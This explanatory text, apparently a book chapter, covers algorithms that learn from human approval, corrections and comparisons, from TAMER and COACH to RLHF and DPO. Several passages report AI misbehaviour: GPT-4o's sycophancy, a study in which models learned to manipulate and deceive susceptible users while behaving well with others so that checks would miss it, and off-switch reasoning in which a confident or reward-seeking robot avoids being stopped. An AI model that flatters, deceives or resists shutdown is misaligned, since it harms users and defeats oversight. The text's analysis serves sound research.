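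The simplest repair is to set γ to 0, so that the learner considers only the reward for its next move. On the doorstep, the dog then goes in, because jumping back brings a minus and going in does not. Any discount factor below about 0.54 also removes the loop in that example, because the rewards of the next round no longer make up for the minus from the flowerbed. TAMER, the algorithm that skips silent tries, sets γ to 0. Knox and Stone were the first to notice that most other designers who used human reward had also chosen lower discount factors than is usual with programmed rewards. Positive circuits are a good reason for this choice.

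A learner that ignores future rewards loses the main advantage of having a reward. It learns which moves the teacher likes but not what goal they serve, so the teacher has to supervise every step. If a delivery van blocks the path to the house, a dog that learns this way doesn't know that the house is still worth reaching.

Knox and Stone's other proposal still has the learner count future rewards, but changes what it believes about the task. In the original version, reaching the goal ends the episode, so no more rewards follow. If people are generous with rewards, the learner therefore treats success as a kind of penalty. In the "continuing" version, the goal leads straight back to the start, and rewards after that still count. For the dog, going in now leads to another walk from the gate, without the minus for the flowerbed. The cycle +1, +1, +1, 0 is worth 7.88 at a discount factor of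 0.9, compared with 5.76 for the cycle through the flowers. General generosity also stops mattering, because adding the same amount to every reward no longer changes which behaviour is best.

This worked well on the small grid. In a new experiment with 107 trainers, robots learned about equally well at every discount factor γ below 1. Knox and Stone then put the robots that had learned the task in two unfamiliar situations. From ten squares off the usual route, 18 of the 19 robots trained with γ at 0.99 found the goal every time. When an obstacle blocked the usual route, 9 of those 19 found another way, and none of the robots trained with γ below 0.9 did. The robots trained with γ at 0.99 had apparently learned something about where their teachers wanted them to go.

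The repair depends on a learner that can work out the consequences of each new reward for every square, which is feasible with 30 squares but not in most real tasks. Knox and Stone also tried a program that concentrated its calculations on squares near the robot, as practical algorithms tend to do. It typically needed 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, while the program that covered every square needed 70. The likely cause is again the teacher's generosity. Squares the robot has visited have collected praise, while unvisited squares are still at zero, so the robot tends to stay where it is.

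In a version with a pit as well as a goal, where reaching either ended the episode, the program with cruder calculations succeeded more often than the thorough one. Knox and Stone suspect that the cruder program was worse at finding the loops. If so, improving the algorithm made the robot less useful to its teacher, because it got better at collecting approval rather than at reaching the goal. They recommend short-sighted learning for present applications and leave far-sighted learning to research.

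I would add, if this were a workshop, that neither repair helps with the 17 people who rewarded any step on the path.

 

If every step on the path earns the same positive reward, a far-sighted dog can earn as much by pacing up and down as by walking to the house, even when the lesson never ends. A short-sighted dog has no reason to prefer steps towards the house over steps away from it. Both repairs still treat each press as a reward to be collected, which is wrong for these teachers.

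### Thumbs up in ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

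OpenAI's explanation partly concerns the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that ChatGPT's users can give an answer. The update added a reward signal based on these ratings to the signals OpenAI already used in training. OpenAI considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But its best assessment is that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Because the update combined several changes, the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

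The checks before release had a related weakness. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good and users in a comparison test seemed to like the model. Such a test can't easily detect excessive flattery, because flattery can make users like a model more. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in that process, and it released the update.

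Setting the discount factor to 0 would not solve this problem, because a flattering answer can get a thumbs-up immediately, whereas the dog's loop depends on future presses. The assumption that people approve of an answer only if it serves them well fails here.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. The 11 leading models they studied endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Their approval was sincere but, like the candy-eater's habit, a poor guide to what they might want on reflection.

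A learner that can tell its teachers apart may behave even worse. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained language models on approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive users when this earned better ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else, so a check on a random sample of conversations could easily miss the problem. Further safety training, and using another model to filter out bad answers, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Because the users were simulated, the study didn't measure how often this happens with real ones, but the models did find for themselves the kind of trick that Cederborg had used as a thought experiment.

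## What else can a press of an approval button mean?

A learner that collects approval treats each press as valuable in itself. Other learners treat a press as evidence about the task, and their designers disagree about what it is evidence of. A press might be the teacher's rating of the last action, a statement that the action was correct, or a sign that it was better than what the learner usually does. These readings tend to agree on the first few presses but differ when the teacher makes a mistake or stays silent, and when the learner improves.

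### A rating of the last action

TAMER considers only immediate reward, which keeps it out of loops like the one through the flowerbed. Knox and Stone (2009) gave another reason for this design in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. They assume that an attentive teacher has already thought about where an action will lead, so the learner doesn't need to add up future presses. For example, someone who scolds a robot for stacking cups too high is judging the crash they expect.

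The learner keeps a prediction, Ĥ(s, a), of how the teacher would rate action a in situation s. When a press worth h arrives, the learner corrects the prediction by a fraction of its error:

new Ĥ(s, a) = old Ĥ(s, a) + step size × (h − old Ĥ(s, a))

TAMER then picks the action with the highest prediction. If the step size is 0.2 and a plus is worth 1, three pluses raise a new action's prediction from 0 to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.49. In practice the prediction is a weighted sum of features, so a press also changes the predictions for similar situations. TAMER doesn't learn from tries that get no press, because the teacher may have looked away or may have stopped pressing because they were satisfied.

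Knox and Stone's learners do not explore on purpose. If the teacher keeps punishing an action, the learner's predicted feedback for it falls below the prediction for another action, and the learner switches to that other action. This leaves the exploring to the teacher, and it fails if the teacher doesn't know about a good action.

In fast tasks, it is also unclear which action a press refers to. People need at least 0.2 seconds to react, and the simulated car in Knox and Stone's experiment acted about every 0.15 seconds, so a press never referred to the action in progress. Knox and Stone assume that each press is about a single action, and their learner divides the credit among recent actions according to how likely each is to be the target. For the car, they treated all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If a press arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit,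 the one before it gets 25 per cent, and the two before that get 37.5 per cent each.

Nine people trained programs to play Tetris this way, and 19 trained the car. At least a quarter of each group couldn't program, and none of them knew how the algorithm worked. By the third game, the Tetris players were clearing about 66 lines per game. Knox and Stone built a conventional learner that used the game's score instead of a teacher, and it needed hundreds of games to reach about 30 lines per game. The best Tetris program in their comparison cleared more than 500,000 lines, but only after 3,000 games. The trained cars beat a conventional learner tuned for a quick start, but one tuned for a longer run caught up with them after about five attempts.

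These results show that ordinary people can teach a learner that interprets presses as ratings, but not that people mean them as ratings. The rival programs had no teacher, so another interpretation of the same presses might have worked just as well.

### A label that is sometimes wrong

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) treats each press as a label that marks the action right or wrong, rather than as a rating. People sometimes mislabel actions, so the model includes C, the probability that a label is correct. If C is 1, the teacher is always right. If C is 0.5, the labels carry no information, and if C is 0, the teacher is always wrong, which is as informative as always being right.

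The update rule follows from Bayes' rule. If the action is right, each plus has probability C and each minus has probability 1 − C, and if it is wrong these are the other way round. A plus and a minus therefore cancel out, and only the difference d, the number of pluses minus the number of minuses, matters. If the learner starts at even odds,

P(action is right) = C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

With C at 0.8 and two more pluses than minuses, this is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94 per cent. With C at 0.7, the same labels give 84 per cent.

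Eleven pluses and nine minuses also give 94 per cent when C is 0.8. But a teacher who is right four times in five would rarely contradict themselves that often, so the labels are evidence that C is lower. A learner with a fixed C can't take this into account. The formula also treats each label as an independent judgement, but Cederborg and colleagues point out that someone who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. Ten pluses for a wrong action, from a person who has misunderstood the situation, would make the learner almost certain that the action is right.

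The learners in these experiments also had a reward function, such as Pac-Man's score, and used the labels to steer their exploration. For each move, they multiplied a probability based on their own experience of the game by one based on the labels, then rescaled the results to add up to one. Suppose Pac-Man's experience favours neither left nor right, and the teacher has labelled only left, giving it a probability of 94 per cent. Right has no labels, so its probability stays at 50 per cent, and Pac-Man goes left with probability 0.94 / (0.94 + 0.50), or 65 per cent of the time.

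Griffith and colleagues used labels from a simulated teacher. Cederborg and colleagues repeated the test with labels from their 26 volunteers, who all judged the same recorded games. The researchers set C to 0.7 and measured each learner's average score over 1,000 games. Every learner eventually mastered these boards, so the average mainly reflects how much the labels sped up learning.

| Source of the labels | Score, first board | Score, second board |
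|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "could be better" | 459 | 410 |

Cederborg and colleagues had expected the simulated teacher to do best. It made no mistakes by its own standard, but that standard allowed only one way of winning. It marked any other move as wrong, even one that belonged to a different winning strategy, whereas people approved of several good strategies. A designer who tests a teacher model only on simulated teachers can miss this kind of difference.

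The instructions also affected how useful the volunteers' labels were. Each volunteer first judged the games without any mention of silence. Half of them then judged mirrored versions of the same games after being told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and their labels became much less useful. The other half were told the opposite and did about as well as before, so tiredness probably doesn't explain the drop. More likely, the instructions also changed what the buttons meant. The first group was supposed to press minus whenever Pac-Man could have done better, and plus only when they were sure a move was the best. A minus could then refer to an acceptable move, which the algorithm still counted as wrong.

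Cederborg and colleagues also varied how the learner interpreted silence. Counting it as approval improved the scores, and worked better than counting it as criticism even for the volunteers who had been told that silence would mean "could be better". The recorded moves were better than random ones, so approving of them could improve the scores whatever the volunteers meant by silence. When the researchers replaced the human labels with a plus for every recorded move, or with a minus for every one, the pluses worked significantly better. Cederborg and colleagues say that tests in other tasks would be needed to settle whether people mean silence as approval regardless of what they are told.

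The formula needs a separate count for every action in every situation, so it can't help a robot that never sees exactly the same camera image twice. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replace the counts with a neural network that generalises from labelled situations to similar ones. In their simulations, it did as well as or better than the alternatives on average.

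### What silence means depends on the teacher

Basic policy shaping learns nothing from silence. Peng, Loftin and colleagues (2015), in *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, consider this wasteful, because trainers may withhold a reward or a punishment on purpose. Loftin and colleagues' model from the table-clearing example learns from such silences, using an error rate ε and silence rates μ+ and μ−.

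If the learner starts at even odds, the model comes down to one line:

odds that the action is right = ((1 − ε) / ε)^d × S^k

Here d is again pluses minus minuses, k is the number of silences, and S is the probability of silence after a right action divided by its probability after a wrong one. With ε at 0.2, each plus multiplies the odds by 4 and each minus divides them by 4, *whatever the teacher's habits are*. The habits affect only S:

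| Teacher | μ+ | μ− | S | P(right) after three silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly complains | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.85 | 96% |
| Equally silent either way | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| Mainly praises | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 4% |

For the middle teacher, S is 1, so the silences drop out and leave the policy shaping formula with C = 1 − ε. Policy shaping is therefore the right method for a teacher whose silence does not depend on the quality of the action. For the other two teachers, it discards the evidence in their silences. A learner that mistakes one of these two for the other does worse than one that ignores silence, because it treats three silences as strong evidence for the opposite of what the teacher meant.

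In Loftin and colleagues' user studies, two algorithms built on this model learned faster than algorithms that treated feedback as numbers. The task was a contextual bandit, in which the learner's action has no effect on the next situation. Clearing a table is harder because each action affects the situation that follows. Loftin and colleagues report similar results for sequential tasks like that, but with simulated trainers.

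The advantage also depends on the trainer having stable habits. *Learning Something from Nothing*, which reports further user studies, suggests that an algorithm may be able to learn from silence if the trainer uses a consistent strategy. A teacher who praises a robot's early successes and then goes quiet because it has learned the task is not consistent in this sense, since their silence at first means that the robot has not yet succeeded and later means that it is doing fine and should carry on.

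### A comparison with what the learner usually does

TAMER, policy shaping and the strategy-aware model assume that the teacher's response depends on the action and the situation, but not on how the learner has been behaving. Several researchers had noticed that trainers praise less as a learner improves, which doesn't fit this assumption. But tired trainers would also praise less, so MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, designed an experiment to separate the two explanations.

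Online participants trained a cartoon dog to reach a goal as fast as possible without crossing some green squares. They heard beforehand that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at this and saw an example of each. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path. The dog then made three walks, and participants responded to each step on a slider from −50 to 50. Only the first two walks differed between groups. The third was the detour for everyone, so tiredness could not explain a difference in how the groups judged its start.

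MacGlashan and colleagues' hypothesis was that people report something close to the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the expected total reward if the learner takes action a now and then behaves as usual. V is the expected total if it behaves as usual from the start. If the path through the green squares has a value of 0, the detour 1 and the shortest path 2, then the detour is an improvement of 1 for a bad dog, no change for an alright dog and a loss of 1 for a good dog.

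| First two walks | Third walk | Predicted by the advantage | Mean response | Median response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the green squares | Detour | Positive | +9.8 | +24 |
| Detour | Detour | Zero | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Shortest path | Detour | Negative | −10.8 | −18 |

People rewarded the first step of the detour when the dog had been doing worse before, and punished it otherwise. The action and the situation were the same in every group, so this is strong evidence against treating the feedback as a fixed rating or label.

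The experiment is weaker evidence that people's feedback reports the advantage. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of zero, so a person reporting the advantage exactly would neither reward nor punish it. But people did punish it, and their responses did not differ significantly from those to the dog that had got worse. Perhaps they compared the dog both with its past behavior and with the path they were supposed to be teaching, and so punished it for not making progress.

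The advantage does capture some habits that animal trainers learn deliberately. A trainer may praise a mediocre action while it is an improvement and punish it once the animal can do better. The three values above imply the same pattern for the detour. Under policy shaping, the praise and punishment would cancel out, leaving the algorithm with no information about the action.

MacGlashan and colleagues built a learner on this reading and named it COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In an ordinary actor-critic method, one part of the program (the actor) picks actions, while another (the critic) estimates how much better or worse than expected each one turned out. In COACH, the person is the critic. After feedback f on action a in situation s, the learner changes the numbers θ that control its policy by

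change in θ = α × f × ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

Here ∇π(a | s) is the direction of change in θ that raises the action's probability fastest, and α is a step size. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves the policy unchanged. Dividing by the action's probability compensates for rare actions receiving feedback less often.

Suppose a learner scores two actions and chooses between them by the Boltzmann formula with β at 1. If the scores start equal and α is 1, four pluses for the same action raise its probability from 50 per cent to 73, 82, 87 and then 90. Each plus has less effect than the one before, because the probability is already closer to 100 per cent.

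If f is the advantage, these changes push the policy towards more reward on average, and it settles at a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. For this guarantee to hold, the teacher would have to know the learner's policy, which they can only guess by watching, and the size of their feedback would have to match the size of the advantage.

### How COACH did in tests

MacGlashan and colleagues first compared three learners on a simulated grid, with three kinds of simulated teacher. Q-learning, a standard reward maximiser, did best when the feedback was the reward for the task itself. When the feedback marked each action as right or wrong, Q-learning got stuck in the praise loops described in the last section, and TAMER did slightly better than COACH. When the feedback was the advantage, COACH did best, while 29 per cent of the TAMER runs did not improve in 100 attempts.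 Each learner did best with the teacher it was designed for, but the comparison does not show which kind of teacher is common.

They then trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The trainer was one of the researchers and used a game controller with buttons worth +1, −1 and +4. To allow for delayed presses, the program applied feedback to the action six steps (about 0.2 seconds) earlier, and to the actions before that with decreasing weight. This weight halved roughly every half a second for +1 and −1 but took nearly four minutes to halve for +4, so one +4 press could reinforce a whole sequence of actions.

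The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball or backing away from it, each in less than two minutes. The trainer taught one of them with a technique from animal training. After teaching the robot to follow the ball, the trainer used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and pressed +4. The robot would then go to the cylinder by itself. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but neither of the two that the trainer built up from parts.

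One failure shows how the two readings differ. The researchers taught the TAMER robot to stay still near the ball with many rapid presses, which added up to a large rating, and to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it with a single press, it drove off. Suppose it had predicted a rating of 5 for staying and 4 for driving. With a step size of 0.5, a press worth 1 lowers the prediction for staying to 3, below the prediction for driving. TAMER lowers its prediction for an action when a positive rating is smaller than expected, whereas COACH strengthens the action after any positive rating.

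The trainer in these trials knew both algorithms and deliberately used the strategies that COACH was built for. The trials therefore show that the method works on a real robot with a suitable teacher, but not that it suits most people. The same limit applies to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019), which combined COACH with a neural network that learned from the screen images of the game Minecraft. Two of the researchers acted as trainers and taught the program to find a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room, each in 10 to 15 minutes with fewer than 100 presses. Most of their presses on the gold block task were negative, unlike the presses of the ordinary trainers who praised Sophie and the Tetris programs.

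Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) later analyzed COACH theoretically in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*. They considered three things a teacher might report: the immediate reward for an action, whether the action was correct, and its advantage. The abstract lists all three as cases in which COACH can behave suboptimally, but in the analysis they accept the original argument that COACH should converge under advantage feedback, so their objection concerns the other two.

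COACH is flawed because it ignores the discount factor γ and counts later rewards in full. In one example, going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 at once. Left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. A teacher with γ at 0.5 values left at 9 and right at 10, but COACH still goes left because it values left at 14.

Shah and colleagues' repair, E-COACH, multiplies the change after each press by γ^t, where t is the number of steps since the attempt began. They prove that it converges under all three kinds of feedback, though possibly only to a local optimum, and it did well with all three in a simulated grid. It could be a problem for real teachers, because someone who corrects a mistake late in a long attempt would see almost no effect. If γ is 0.9, a press at step 50 has about half a per cent of the weight of a press at the start.

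### The same correct action ten times

Suppose a robot puts a cup away correctly ten times in a row. The readings predict different responses from the teacher. A teacher who praises less as the robot improves might give four pluses and then six silences, and the readings also lead to different conclusions from that feedback. The table uses the numbers from the examples above: a step size of 0.2 for TAMER, C at 0.8, ε at 0.2, and the two-action learner for COACH.

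| Reading | Expected from the teacher over ten tries | Learner's view after four pluses and six silences |
|---|---|---|
| Rating (TAMER) | Much the same rating whenever they respond | Predicted rating of 0.59, the same as after the fourth plus |
| Label (policy shaping) | Eight pluses and two minuses if they always respond, in any order | 99.6% likely to be right, the same as after the fourth plus |
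| Strategy-aware, teacher mainly praises | About seven pluses and three silences, in any order | About 33% likely to be right |
| Strategy-aware, teacher mainly complains | About seven silences, two minuses and one plus, in any order | Over 99.9% likely to be right |
| Advantage (COACH) | Praise that shrinks to nothing as the robot adopts the action | Chooses the action 90% of the time, the same as after the fourth plus |

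Only the advantage interpretation predicts that praise comes first and silence follows. TAMER and policy shaping don't predict this order, but the silence doesn't mislead them because they learn nothing from it. The learner that infers the most from silence does worst. If it assumes that the teacher mainly praises, which is the more common type and a natural guess after four pluses, six silences lead it to conclude that a correct action is probably wrong. To recover, it would need to revise its model of the teacher's habits.

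TAMER is safe only while the teacher presses at full strength or not at all. If the teacher instead fades the praise by pressing more weakly, TAMER predicts a lower rating for the action, and the robot may abandon it, as the TurtleBot did. Knox and Stone suspected from the start that trainers raise their standards as a learner improves, and wanted a model that could follow such changes. Such a model works if the ratings of all the actions fall together, but a learner that keeps repeating its best action gets new ratings only for that action.

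Silence at the end of a lesson can also mean that the teacher has stopped teaching. Most of the people who trained the Tetris programs had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, because they didn't think they could teach the program any more. The Minecraft trainers were still watching near the end of the patrol task. Arumugam and colleagues saw their feedback increase when the program forgot part of what it had learned, and almost disappear once it was patrolling correctly again.

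## What do comparisons, corrections and attempts to switch a machine off tell a learner?

Besides pressing an approval button, people show what they want by pushing a robot's arm lower, saying which of two answers they prefer, or switching the machine off. Jeon and colleagues fit all of these into one teacher model, which they call reward-rational choice. The teacher chooses from a set of options, each of which stands for something the robot might do. The choice follows the Boltzmann formula, applied to the rewards of those possible robot behaviors.

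A push or the click of a switch has no reward of its own, so the designer needs a rule that turns it into robot behaviour. Jeon and colleagues call this rule a grounding. To use the formula for a new kind of signal, the designer has to specify the options the teacher could have chosen from and the robot behaviour each one stands for.

| Signal | The teacher's options | What each option stands for |
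|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on show | That behaviour |
| Push on the robot's arm | Every push the person could have given | The planned movement, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Switching off | Switch off, or do nothing | Staying still from now on, or carrying out the plan |
| Instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | Any behaviour that fits the words, all equally likely |
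| Plus or minus | Plus, or minus | What the robot did, or what the teacher expected of it |

The learner sees the options a person chose from only when the person makes a comparison. For corrections and attempts to switch the machine off, the designer has to guess the options, and the guess changes what the learner concludes. Suppose someone pushes a robot's arm down by 10 centimetres while it carries a cup. If the designer assumes the person could have chosen any push, then the person also rejected 5 and 20 centimetres, so the learner has evidence that about 10 is right. Jeon and colleagues describe another method in which the only options are the original movement and the improved one. With that method, the learner can conclude from the same push that 10 centimetres lower is better than no change, but not whether 20 would be better still.

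A learner can better interpret an instruction by considering what else the person could have said. A robot that never moves obeys "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stay still would probably have told it to.

This model also treats doing nothing as a choice. Suppose a plan is worth either 1 or −1 to the owner, stopping is worth 0, and β is 1. The owner leaves the robot running 73 per cent of the time if the plan is good and 27 per cent if it is bad, so each time they could stop it but don't, the odds that the plan is good are multiplied by 2.7. If the owner was out of the room and couldn't switch it off, a learner that still counts this as a choice becomes more confident in the plan without any evidence.

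The designer also has to choose β. Jeon and colleagues justify the Boltzmann formula by considering a teacher whose choices fall short of the best by a certain amount on average. Of all the ways of choosing with that average shortfall, the formula gives the one that spreads probability most evenly over the options, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β. This argument is a reason to use the formula when the designer knows nothing else about the teacher's mistakes, but it isn't evidence that people make mistakes in this pattern.

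A teacher who can respond in several ways reveals something by choosing one. An owner who switches the machine off when a nudge would have been easy presumably thinks a nudge would not have been enough. Jeon and colleagues apply the same formula to this choice between kinds of signal, so the learner can use it as further evidence.

### When a robot should let someone switch it off

Jeon and colleagues take their off-switch example from *The Off-Switch Game*, in which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) ask when a robot has a reason to leave a person in control. The robot has a proposed action but doesn't know how much the person would like it. It can take that action at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide.

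Suppose the action is worth either 2 or −2 to the person, switching off is worth 0, and the robot is 60 per cent confident that the action is good. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 on average. If the person always decides correctly, they stop every bad action, so waiting for their decision is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. With β at 1, the person decides correctly 88 per cent of the time, and waiting is worth a little less.

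| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.96 |
| 80% | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.36 |
| 95% | 1.80 | 1.90 | 1.66 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.76 |

Waiting for a perfect judge to decide never leaves the robot worse off, and it helps whenever the robot has any doubt. With a fallible judge and equal stakes on both sides, waiting is better than acting only if the person is more likely to be right than the robot is. At 95 per cent confidence, the robot in the last column does better, by its own calculation, if it acts without asking.

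Deference therefore depends on the robot's doubt about what the person wants and on its opinion of the person's judgement. A robot that is wrongly certain of what the person wants has no reason to defer, and neither does one that underestimates the person's judgement and treats attempts to stop it as mistakes. The argument also assumes the robot is trying to do what the person wants. A robot whose goal is to collect button presses would have a reason to keep the switch out of reach, since it can't collect any more once it is off.

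### The formula behind language model training

Jeon and colleagues also let a simulated learner choose which kind of signal to ask for. Demonstrations were the most informative at first, when the learner had little data, and comparisons became more useful later for fine adjustments. Developers of language models follow the same order, first training a model to imitate human text and example answers, then asking people which of two answers to the same prompt is better.

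For this they usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it, each answer has a hidden strength p, and a judge prefers answer i to answer j with probability

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

If each strength is the exponential of a reward, this is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with β absorbed into the scale of the rewards. The probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If people choose answer A over answer B 80 per cent of the time, A's reward must be higher than B's by the natural logarithm of 80/20, or about 1.4. If they also choose B over C 80 per cent of the time, A's reward is about 2.8 higher than C's. The model then predicts that people will choose A over C 94 per cent of the time, even though nobody has compared those two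 answers.

A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Developers fit it to people's choices by maximum likelihood, using the Bradley-Terry formula. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well, with the penalty described earlier for straying from its base policy.

Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model. For any given reward, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the old probability of each answer by exp(reward / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to one. Turning this around gives the reward in terms of the policy:

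reward = λ × log(new probability / old probability) + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it drops out when we subtract one reward from another. Developers can therefore put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the language model itself to predict people's choices. If people prefer A to B 80 per cent of the time and λ is 1, training should multiply the ratio of A's probability to B's by four. If λ is 0.1, it should multiply that ratio by about a million.

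The two methods use different training programs but the same teacher model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the Bradley-Terry assumption as a key step in both.

### What people compare when they watch two clips

The formula relates rewards to choices but doesn't specify what the rewards belong to, which matters when people compare two clips of a robot or a game character at work. Most researchers have assumed that people judge each clip by its partial return, the total reward collected within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people respond instead to regret, which is how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best possible behaviour.

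Suppose a robot is trying to reach a door and receives a reward of −1 for each step. In one clip, it starts one step from the door and takes two steps away from it, ending three steps away. In another, it starts five steps away and takes two steps towards the door, also ending three steps away. The rewards in each clip add up to −2, so the usual model predicts a 50:50 choice between them.

When each action has a predictable result, regret is

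regret = best total from the start − (reward in the clip + best total from the end)

Regret is −1 − (−2 − 3) = 4 for the robot that walks away from the door and −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the one that walks towards it. With this difference of 4, the Boltzmann formula predicts that people will choose the robot walking towards the door 98 per cent of the time.

The two accounts also differ when luck is involved. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high summed reward, but their regret is also high if the ticket cost more than it was worth on average, because regret measures the quality of the decision.

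Knox and colleagues tested both models on people. Their subjects learned a game in which a delivery van drives on a grid of 100 squares. Each step cost $1 or $2, reaching the destination earned $50, and hitting a sheep lost $50 and ended the game. The subjects then compared pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game or not paid attention, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people. Since everyone had learned the same rewards, they could calculate what each model predicted.

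They scored the models by the average negative logarithm of the probability given to each choice, where lower is better. Regret scored 0.57, summed reward 0.62 and a coin toss 0.69, which correspond to typical probabilities of roughly 57, 54 and 50 per cent for the person's actual choice. Regret was the better model, but both left most of the variation in people's choices unexplained. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to favour the clip that improved the van's position more, which is more direct evidence that the sum is not all that counts.

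Knox and colleagues then used the choices to train learners. Both models led to nearly perfect driving when data was plentiful, but the regret model did so more often when there was less. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons purely to improve the summed-reward learner's performance. Without that batch, it drove worse than a van that moved at random.

One cause is that adding a constant to the reward for every step can change the task without changing the predicted choices. Suppose the robot dog loses 1 point for every step it takes before going indoors. Adding 2 to the reward for every step turns that loss into a gain of 1, so the robot should never reach the door. But if two clips have the same length, the addition raises both sums equally and leaves the predicted choice between them unchanged. A learner therefore can't distinguish the two tasks if the choices are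 based on summed reward. Choices based on regret would differ between the tasks, because moving away from the door is a mistake in the first and good play in the second.

The regret model requires more of both the teacher and the learner. It assumes that people can recognise good play, which is doubtful for a beginner judging chess. The learner has to estimate the best possible behaviour under every reward function it considers.

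*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why learning from summed reward has worked so well, even if people don't choose that way. When people choose by regret, a learner that assumes they choose by summed reward learns how much worse each step is than the best one available, rather than the step's reward. The best step in any situation scores 0 and every other step scores below 0, so a program that treats these scores as rewards still behaves perfectly.

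Small errors can spoil this, because if the learned numbers around some loop add up to slightly more than 0, the program will circle for ever. Knox and colleagues compared such programs with ones that took the highest-scoring step each time. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and in 73 of those 75, the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better.

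They apply the same idea to chatbots. Developers usually train a chatbot as if the conversation ended after each answer, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. This is hard to justify if a rating reflects only the reward for that answer. But if the rating reflects regret, meaning how far the answer falls short of the best one once the rest of the conversation is taken into account, then choosing the highest-scoring answer is correct. The program is the same under both interpretations. Regret is therefore the more coherent account of current practice, but the grid experiments don't show that people judge a chatbot's answers by regret.

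### Changing the teacher instead of the model

When people don't fit the assumed model, a designer can also try to change how they choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tried this with the delivery game, keeping the rewards the same and changing only what people were shown, taught or asked when comparing clips.

| Change | People per group | Closer to summed reward? | Closer to regret? |
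|---|---|---|---|
| Show the sum or the regret beside each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to work it out, in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game, then test in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change only the question | 9 | Slightly | No clear effect |

Showing people the figures proves only that they can be influenced, because calculating those figures requires already knowing the reward function. The other methods can be used in practice. The simplest of them replaced the question "Which path do you prefer?" with one about immediate outcomes or one about good decision-making.

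Tiredness may explain the failure in the third row. People who had learned to calculate regret and then had to learn a new game reported more trouble concentrating. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people were already closer to the regret model than the specially trained group was to summed reward. This comparison supports the 2022 result.

Wording can also have effects that the designer didn't intend. In a version of the game where tunnels sent the van to random places, the researchers asked one group which path they would prefer to start with. They hoped this would make people consider where the van ended up, even when that was due to luck. The group's answers did not shift significantly in that direction, but they did shift significantly towards judging the decisions.

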